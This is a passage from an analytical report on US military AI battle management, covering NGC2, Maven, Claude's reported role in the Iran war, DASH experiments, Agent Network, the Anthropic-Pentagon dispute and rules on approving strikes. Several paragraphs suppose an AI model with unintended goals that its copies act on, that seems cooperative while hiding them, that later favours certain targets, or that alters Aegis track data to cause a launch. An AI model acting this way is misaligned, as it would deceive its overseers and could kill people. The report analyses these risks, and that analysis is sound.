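Allies are making similar choices. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for the headquarters that runs its military operations. Britain plans its own "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons. China's armed forces are developing a concept that the Pentagon translates as "multi-domain precision warfare", in which networks and AI would help find weak points in an opponent's systems and direct strikes against them. Outsiders know much less about which parts of the Chinese system work, so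 it is hard to say whether China depends more heavily on common software.

### Physical and logical single points

A physical single point is a piece of equipment, such as a server or a satellite terminal, whose loss would stop many other things from working. A logical single point is something many machines share, such as a data format or an AI model, so a fault in it shows up in all of them. A network can be well protected against physical failure and still have several logical single points.

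NGC2's designers have paid close attention to physical failure. At the Ivy Mass exercise, Ellis's own Stryker armoured vehicle served as the main hub. Bailey and Walker explain that hubs carry enough computing power to run applications locally when outside links are poor, while other vehicles connect to them as "spokes". An enemy who destroyed one vehicle or jammed one satellite link would not necessarily stop the rest of the network. But in The Washington Times (2025), Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who oversees the Army's planning for future command and control, calls sharing data over a radio mesh "complicated" when satellites are unavailable.

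Recovery also seems to work, at least in exercises. In one test before Capstone 6, simulated jamming cut a unit off from its brigade and division. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* quotes a soldier as saying that data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions again once the jamming stopped. A commander would want this after a lost connection, but it is less reassuring if a record is wrong, because the reconnected unit would receive the mistake along with everything else.

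Four kinds of shared component seem most important for battle management software.

| Shared component | How one fault could spread | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Data format and translation tools | A tool converts a label wrongly, and every application that reads the label shows the same mistake | NGC2 has a common data layer, with translation tools from Raft |
| Identity service, which checks who may read or change data | It locks many users out, or gives a program access to records it should not change | The Army describes layered security for NGC2 but has published little about this part |
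| Update channel | A faulty or harmful update reaches many units before anyone stops it | NGC2's common baseline includes tools for deploying software |
| AI model | Copies of the model make the same mistake in many headquarters | Maven's language tools relied on one company's models until a contract dispute in 2026 |

As an example of the first row, suppose an older radar uses a certain code for "unidentified", and a translation tool converts that code to "hostile". Everyone on the mesh would then see the radar's unidentified contacts as hostile. Replacing the radar or switching to a spare computer with the same tool would not help. Information that had not passed through the tool could help, such as a call to the radar's crew or a report from an aircraft with its own sensors.

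The old, incompatible systems that GAO criticises provide some of this protection by accident, because a bad update to one command's software cannot easily affect a command that uses different software. That would be a poor reason to keep them, since they also slow forces down and make it harder to identify friendly troops from another service. But each time NGC2 or Maven replaces one of them, the Army loses a system whose errors were independent of the others', and it may not notice the loss until it needs a second system to check the first.

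An AI model is an unusual shared component because its faults can be hard to find by reading code. If several headquarters use the same model, an officer who checks a doubtful answer with a colleague at another one may get the same wrong answer. If training had given the model an unintended goal, every copy would start with that goal, and the copies might all act on it without communicating. Using models from different companies should reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much if the companies train on similar data with similar methods.

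Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI models and that adding others to classified systems took a lot of work. He promised never to depend on one model again. Having several models would help if a supplier withdrew, because staff could switch to another. It would help less if a model's bad advice was hard to spot, because somebody would first have to realise the need to switch.

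Large shared data stores raise a similar problem. The DoW Inspector General (2026) audited Advana, a repository that collects data from 437 systems across the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (DoW). The office in charge had connected 78 of 387 source systems without first making the required data-sharing agreements. The audit also found problems with how 26 of 29 privileged users had received their access.

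Advana is mainly for administration and analysis, and nothing in these findings suggests that anyone tampered with the data. However, MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon is separating Advana's financial functions from a new War Data Platform, which will support warfighting and intelligence. The same weaknesses would be worrying there. Officials might well fix them in the move, but the audit suggests that the Pentagon can connect systems faster than it checks the connections.

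### What happened when users depended on one provider

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is probably the best real example of military dependence on one company. Ukrainian forces began using it soon after Russia's 2022 invasion and still use it to send drone video, coordinate artillery and keep headquarters in touch with the front. SpaceX can restrict service by area. Reuters reported in July 2025 that during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022, Elon Musk told engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service.

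Ukrainian troops lost video from surveillance drones, and artillery units that relied on Starlink had trouble hitting their targets. A Ukrainian official said an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. Ukraine still took the town that autumn, so the loss seems to have delayed the offensive without stopping it. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Other restrictions are less disputed. Musk has confirmed that he refused a Ukrainian request to activate coverage near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

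SpaceX had no authority over Ukrainian soldiers, but it could make some of their attacks much harder by changing a service the attacks depended on. An AI that controlled a shared data layer might have comparable power. Two important differences are that people made the decisions at SpaceX, and that Ukrainian troops could tell fairly quickly that they had lost their connection, even if they did not know why.

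On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed internal software services that run the core of its network. Thousands of satellites were still in orbit and the terminals still worked, so this was a software failure in a system with a great deal of redundant hardware. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said service went down along the entire front. Some units continued combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance.

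The outage was especially serious for anyone who had centralised their information. Reuters quoted the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, as saying that units which depended on the cloud could practically lose their ability to fight when the connection failed. The founder recommended local communication systems that do not need the internet. NGC2's hubs work in much the same way. But the Army still uses some Starlink terminals. Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish article that draws on Breaking Defense, mentions that soldiers at Capstone 6 put wet T-shirts on them to keep them from overheating.

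Russian troops had also come to depend on Starlink, using terminals obtained through unofficial channels and sometimes mounting them on attack drones. In February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked all others in Ukrainian territory. Ukrainian officials said the block badly disrupted Russian command and stopped assaults in many places. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not registered their terminals in time.

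Russian forces fell back on radio links, cables and other satellites, which were slower or harder to move. Ukraine retook around 200 square kilometres in the middle of that month, and the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank, judged that Ukrainian troops were probably taking advantage of the block. It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the Starlink block, because Moscow was also restricting Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used. Still, a change to a list of permitted devices visibly affected the battlefield within days, without anyone having to destroy a terminal. An identity service could have roughly the same effect inside a military network, by accident or on purpose.

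The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is the clearest case of a fault in an update channel. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. That morning it sent out a small configuration file that called for 21 pieces of input, but the software expected only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file had already disabled about 8.5 million machines.

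Microsoft said the affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the effects were much larger than that share suggests because airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services used CrowdStrike's software on important machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Some hospitals postponed operations, and some airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand. Technicians often had to visit each computer, start it in a special mode and delete the faulty file. About ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that around 99% of the affected systems were working again.

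The same reasoning might apply to Maven, whose users are a small share of the armed forces but work in places that many others depend on. CrowdStrike's customers had separate networks and often no connection with one another, but they failed together because they all trusted the same supplier to update their software automatically. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes or ran other operating systems were unaffected. A military unit cut off by jamming might also avoid a bad update, unless it installed the update on reconnecting.

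CrowdStrike has since begun sending such files to small groups of machines first, so that it can stop if they crash. This is a sensible remedy for obvious faults, but it would probably do little against an AI model that worked normally for the first few units to receive it and then began to favour certain targets or routes months later. Every user of Starlink or CrowdStrike could see that something had stopped working. Staff at a headquarters with a slightly wrong picture might not notice, because they would still have a map on the screen and recommendations to choose from.

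## What do AI models do inside these systems today?

AI models in American battle management software mostly find objects in images, search and summarise reports, rank targets, and draft plans for staff to choose from. In 2026 the Pentagon has also been adding AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. No public account describes a model ordering a strike, but models now prepare much of the information commanders review before ordering one.

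The uses differ in how much a person still has to do before any unit moves or fires.

| Use | What the model produces | What usually happens before forces act |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | A box and a label on an image | An analyst checks the label, and staff decide whether the object is a target |
| Summarising reports | A short text | An officer reads it and draws conclusions |
| Answering questions | A reply based on the system's data | The same, except that the officer chose the question |
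| Ranking targets | An ordered list | Staff vet the targets and someone approves them |
| Proposing courses of action | Plans that name units, weapons and times | A commander picks one and staff turn it into orders |
| Acting across systems | Searches, alerts, new records or tasks | Possibly nothing, if the agent has permission to act |

The order is only approximate. A summary can matter more than a draft plan if the commander reads the summary and ignores the plan.

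Computer-vision models analyse the images, while large language models do much of the work with text. CSIS cites an estimate from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold gain. CSIS doesn't explain how the estimate was made. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the agency until 2025, said language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. A claim about the enemy's intentions is much harder to check than a box around a tank, which an analyst can check by looking at the picture, but it may look just as authoritative on the screen.

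### Maven and Claude in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and the War Data Platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the Pentagon's name for its campaign. Over the 38-day air war, that averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the pace of the first 24 hours. Stanley said that the software had cut targeting from days to seconds, and elsewhere that it had cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These may be different parts of the process, but Stanley did not define either.

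Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven's peak daily use of generative AI rose by 4,425%, to about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text, often short words). Maven had around 50,000 users, so that is about 400,000 tokens per user if all of them were active that day. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user of civilian tools uses up to 250,000. Much of Maven's use therefore probably came from programs working through documents rather than officers typing questions. The Pentagon declined to give examples from the war, but a spokesperson said Maven can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

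The language model inside Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Reports of what it did vary a lot. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. According to The Decoder's summary of Washington Post reporting, Maven with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It is unclear from this account whether Claude or another part of Maven did the ranking.

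People who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described a smaller role for Claude. They said it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and Maven uses the results. A missile had hit a girls' school in the town of Minab on the first day, and many people wondered whether Claude had picked the school as a target.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) makes the most detailed case that press coverage exaggerated Claude's importance. Maven's tools for merging data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. According to the article, Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules, acting as a sophisticated interface, and does not directly recommend targets. Without Claude, the operator would just have more steps to do by hand. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a longer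 version of the same argument, concedes that its picture of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative. Both rely heavily on one journalist, Shashank Joshi of The Economist, for their description of Claude's role.

The sceptics are probably right that American forces could have used Maven to find and strike targets without Claude, though more slowly. Their argument is weaker on whether Claude influenced which targets were chosen. If a model condenses thousands of intelligence reports into a page, what it leaves out can affect the target list even if it never recommends a target. Nobody has published the records that would show how often this happened in Iran. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) concludes that it is unclear how, and to what extent, the military was using Maven and other AI tools there.

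*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by researchers at the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a wider list of jobs that AI-enabled tools in Maven can do or support, including assigning and synchronising battlefield assets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. The researchers add that the degree of automation differs between these tasks, and that the amount of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. His statement is compatible with nearly any degree of automation in the earlier steps.

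### How well AI drafts battle plans

The best public figures on AI for battle management come from a series of U.S. Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one part of the job, and the Air Force compares crews who use the tools with crews who do not. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force said AI had made crews seven times faster without adding mistakes.

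The DASH 2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, tested software for matching effectors, which means choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. Six companies and one military team took part. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, so an officer checking all of one company's solutions in that hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each.

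The Air Force said the software was as accurate as humans. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. Both descriptions could be accurate if the human plans also had many errors.

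In one case, the Air Force said, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. It is encouraging that developers could fix most of the problem at once, but this also means that one flaw was making at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British crews. This time the tools had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that AI systems could do this in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

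That gap probably overstates the AI tools' advantage in ordinary work, partly because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.

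The winning tool had a good deal of human help, because the company behind it had reworked all the spreadsheets and text in the briefing documents, about 20 pages that everyone received, so that its software could use them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 functions in the Air Force's model of battle management. Still, the scenario was new to both the people and the tools, and real wars often present new problems. The result suggests that tired or inexperienced staff would often do better to start from the software's plan than from their own.

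The Air Force then combined the tools from the first three experiments in a larger experiment called MASH. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes how they worked in sequence. The first tool recommended actions a force could take against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third added the support each choice would need, such as refuelling. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said the team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take.

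Chaining tools in this way can compound their errors. Hypothetically, if three tools were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, all three would be right only about 73% of the time, though a later tool might catch an earlier mistake. Henley's account of a further DASH experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes government-owned software that connects tools from competing companies. It also describes plans to move successful tools to classified networks, but does not give error rates.

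An Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation, but part of the job is to prepare options for a general who does. Ohlund said MASH was meant to have computers prepare those options and "present the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander".

### Agents in logistics and on Army networks

U.S. Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, uses agents that have no role in choosing targets. During Epic Fury, data scientists and engineers sat on its operations floor for the first time. Officers brought them problems, and they tried to build a working prototype within 24 hours. They made roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks, and about half were still in use by the autumn, according to The Vanguard USA's account of a DefenseScoop interview with Transcom's chief data and AI officer. Nobody outside Transcom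 seems to have checked these figures.

The team deployed all of its tools in Maven. One collected State Department cables and summarised those that might affect access to bases or airspace. Another used aircraft and cargo data to give Transcom's commander a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds, which had previously taken four or five people hours to produce. Others used munitions data to predict demand, or filled gaps in fuel records. A Palantir product called AI Hivemind coordinated and retrained the agents. After Spain blocked access early in the operation, Transcom also used agents to assess airfields.

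These uses can affect where forces go, though none comes close to engagement authority. If an agent wrongly rated an airfield as unsuitable, planners might send aircraft elsewhere, and fuel and ammunition would follow them. The error could also spread beyond Transcom, because some of its data feeds appear on the dashboard of Central Command's commander. But logistics gives people more chances to notice a mistake than targeting does, since an aircrew, for example, will find out fairly soon if an airfield has no fuel.

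The Army has tested AI for command and control most directly in the NGC2 exercises, where image-recognition models started artillery missions and Lattice generated possible responses to a target. CSET studied how the Army resupplies artillery units with ammunition and judged that AI could make this faster with fewer people. It judged that the main obstacle was data rather than software, because much of the information exists only in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that differ from unit to unit.

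MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that a task force began in April 2026 with agents for a handful of jobs and has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. The command wants agents to help operate, defend and attack networks. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that humans still check all the agents' work, but that staff review daily and weekly which tasks the agents could do alone. The Army was also about to award contracts for agents that autonomously detect and respond to threats on its networks.

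The agents matter for battle management because the networks they would operate carry everyone else's orders and data, even though the agents themselves don't plan artillery missions. For example, an agent allowed to disconnect a suspicious computer might cut off a command post.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy and Agent Network

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and launches seven pace-setting projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Taken literally, this covers everything from planning a war to firing a weapon.

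Hegseth also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A new board can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law, and the memo lists testing and certification as possible obstacles. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which may mean getting AI models to do what people intend or agreement between Pentagon offices. If it means the former, Hegseth has explicitly accepted some risk of misaligned AI in exchange for speed. Either way, 30 days is not long to look for unintended goals in a new model.

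The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses involve military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the network is meant to replace the separate tools units might otherwise build.

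According to the Pentagon, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every decision. "Strike" is clear enough, but "select" is harder to interpret, since an agent that scans thousands of reports and presents four options has already excluded most possibilities. The statement also leaves open whether agents may assign tasks that involve no target, such as sending a drone to look at something.

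*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes plans at the contractor Scale AI for agents that would respond to an unclear signal from one sensor by instantly tasking a better sensor to investigate. Other agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. These are a vendor's plans and don't describe what the commands use.

Stanley told Congress that European Command was also developing agents for decision-making, and that the Pacific command was also working on an AI tool for supply decisions. Staff across the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. Many of these probably do office work, such as searching the legal code.

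Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports two doubts about Agent Network. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This seems a weak objection to agents, which can take more steps or pass a calculation to an ordinary program. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon was enthusiastic about agents but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

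### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first major AI company to put its models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. When the two sides later renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which Hegseth's memo made standard for AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho quote Anthropic as arguing that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons.

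The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability, but its fear was that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The two sides disagree about how the dispute started. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Palantir had warned the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners.

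On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The strikes on Iran began within hours. The military kept using Claude in the war because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months.

Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

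According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic had shown no bad motive but held that this law did not require one. The dissenting judge thought it did require malicious intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

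That reasoning applies to other companies too, because every supplier trains its language model, and training affects how the model behaves after the supplier is no longer involved. The court was concerned with a model that might refuse a lawful order because of its maker's policies. A model with unintended goals would raise a similar problem, but it might appear to cooperate, and the Pentagon would not learn of those goals from the contract.

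Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials asked the court in October to reconsider it. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would discourage companies from adding safeguards.

Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a television interview on 20 November in which he said that Anthropic's terms bar battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for. Asked whether the Pentagon still uses Claude, Michael said it does not use it for "war activities" or the supply chain, which leaves room for other uses.

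By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from other companies on classified systems. Harris and Cho count eight companies, while *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, names seven: OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have said publicly which of these models Maven now uses.

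## Which steps need an authorised human, and which do not?

In American practice, a person with engagement authority has to approve an attack. The main exceptions are self-defence and certain defensive weapons, for which a commander can approve a class of shots in advance. The steps that shape an attack need other kinds of permission, which commanders can delegate widely. Public rules seldom stop software from carrying out these steps. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy applies to weapons, so most battle management software falls partly or wholly outside it.

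### Who may approve an attack

Suppose a drone films people loading crates into a warehouse, and a headquarters wants to bomb the building. The staff first check the rules of engagement, which usually specify how senior the commander approving a planned strike must be. Soldiers under fire normally don't have to ask before shooting back, because the rules preserve units' right to defend themselves. The detailed rules for most operations are secret.

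The staff also need positive identification, which roughly means reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one. Outdated information can lead them to misidentify a target even when everyone has the right coordinates. The data that labelled the school in Minab as a military facility was reportedly out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

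The next step is a collateral damage estimate. Staff work out how far a particular weapon's blast and fragments would reach, compare this with the locations of nearby buildings, and estimate how many civilians would be inside the area, though they can't count people nobody knows are there. They may then choose a smaller bomb or a different hour. If the expected harm is still more than the local commander is authorised to accept, someone more senior decides.

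A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful, including whether it would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. The commander can ask for changes or overrule the staff, and the final decision belongs to the target engagement authority, the person authorised to approve attacks on that kind of target. For a warehouse near homes, that person may be a general, while a much more junior officer may approve fire on a tank that is attacking friendly troops.

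Software can help with nearly all of this, including the damage estimate. Public doctrine makes a person responsible for the result but does not seem to require anyone to work it out by hand.

The latest public edition of the joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60*, dates from 2018. The Pentagon updated the manual in September 2024 and April 2026 but released neither version. Bloomberg saw the newest one, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual's new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

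The chapter describes an aim and doesn't appear to change who may approve a strike today. The manual warns against over-reliance on AI output and makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their areas. However, a commander can be responsible for a list of priorities generated by software, just as commanders have long been responsible for lists written by their staff.

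### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some of these are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

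All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper stating that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

The standard also doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander could study an area, decide that an autonomous weapon is suitable, and let it choose its own targets there. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that human judgment in this sense does not mean a human in the loop. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That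 may describe the Pentagon's practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give the first approval. For the second, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon has had realistic tests, that trained operators can understand its controls, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews for urgent military need.

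Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon reviews lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress gets more information, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and use of these weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

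### How far the directive reaches decision-support software

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover a reconnaissance drone, or an agent that runs a network or plans ammunition deliveries.

Even within a weapon, software may perform many tasks without triggering the senior review. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. Most of the steps before the final decision in the warehouse example would fit this description.

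It is less clear where a weapon system ends. The Pentagon's dictionary defines the term as one or more weapons plus the equipment, people and services they need. By that definition, fire-control software such as AXS might be part of the same weapon system as the howitzer it directs. Maven is harder to classify because it serves many weapons and does a lot of work that involves none. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that it is unclear how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and that autonomy may come to reside more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon.

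The same article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which work with Lattice and can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. A procedure and a design choice therefore keep the drone in the semi-autonomous category. Commanders are not allowed to drop that procedure, because the directive forbids them to use a weapon outside its approved category. But no equivalent rule covers a program that begins by recommending drone flights and later gets permission to order them.

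Other policies apply to decision-support software, but they are weaker. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials in charge of 10 AI projects, among them tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction.

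Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, so many projects probably get little help.

These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. A week after the memorandum was signed, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

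Trump's memorandum also ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in all national security systems, and a classified annex. These could cover Maven and Agent Network more directly than a weapons directive can. The memorandum requires AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals. Under this definition, an AI could not be part of that chain, though it could still prepare the orders passed along it.

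### How a person can approve shots in advance

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, connects radars, computers and missiles. Its crew can write rules for what counts as a threat, such as anything that flies above a certain speed, below a certain height and towards the ship. The crew also chooses how much Aegis may do when an object fits the rules. In the most automatic setting, it can fire without further approval from the crew. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode, in which the crew can stop a launch but doesn't have to order it.

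The automatic mode exists because a crew may not have time to approve each shot. A low, fast missile may give a ship well under a minute, and several arriving together could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. The commander exercises judgment earlier, when writing the rules and deciding when to switch the mode on. The directive exempts weapons of this kind from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption covers only materiel targets, meaning equipment, but equipment can have people in it, and both Patriot and Aegis have been involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft.

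Air-defence crews get permission to fire in advance even without an automatic mode. Under an order called "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not identified as friendly.

Advance approval makes the label on a track much more important. If Aegis has permission to fire at whatever fits the rules, the software that calculates speed, height and direction determines what it fires at. An AI that could change those values might cause a launch without holding engagement authority, though the crew could still stop the launch if they noticed in time. The rules that crews load in wartime are secret, as are the conditions under which commanders may switch to automatic.

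### Who approves the steps around an attack

Seven kinds of decision can shape an attack without being one. The table gives the usual American arrangement, which differs between commands.

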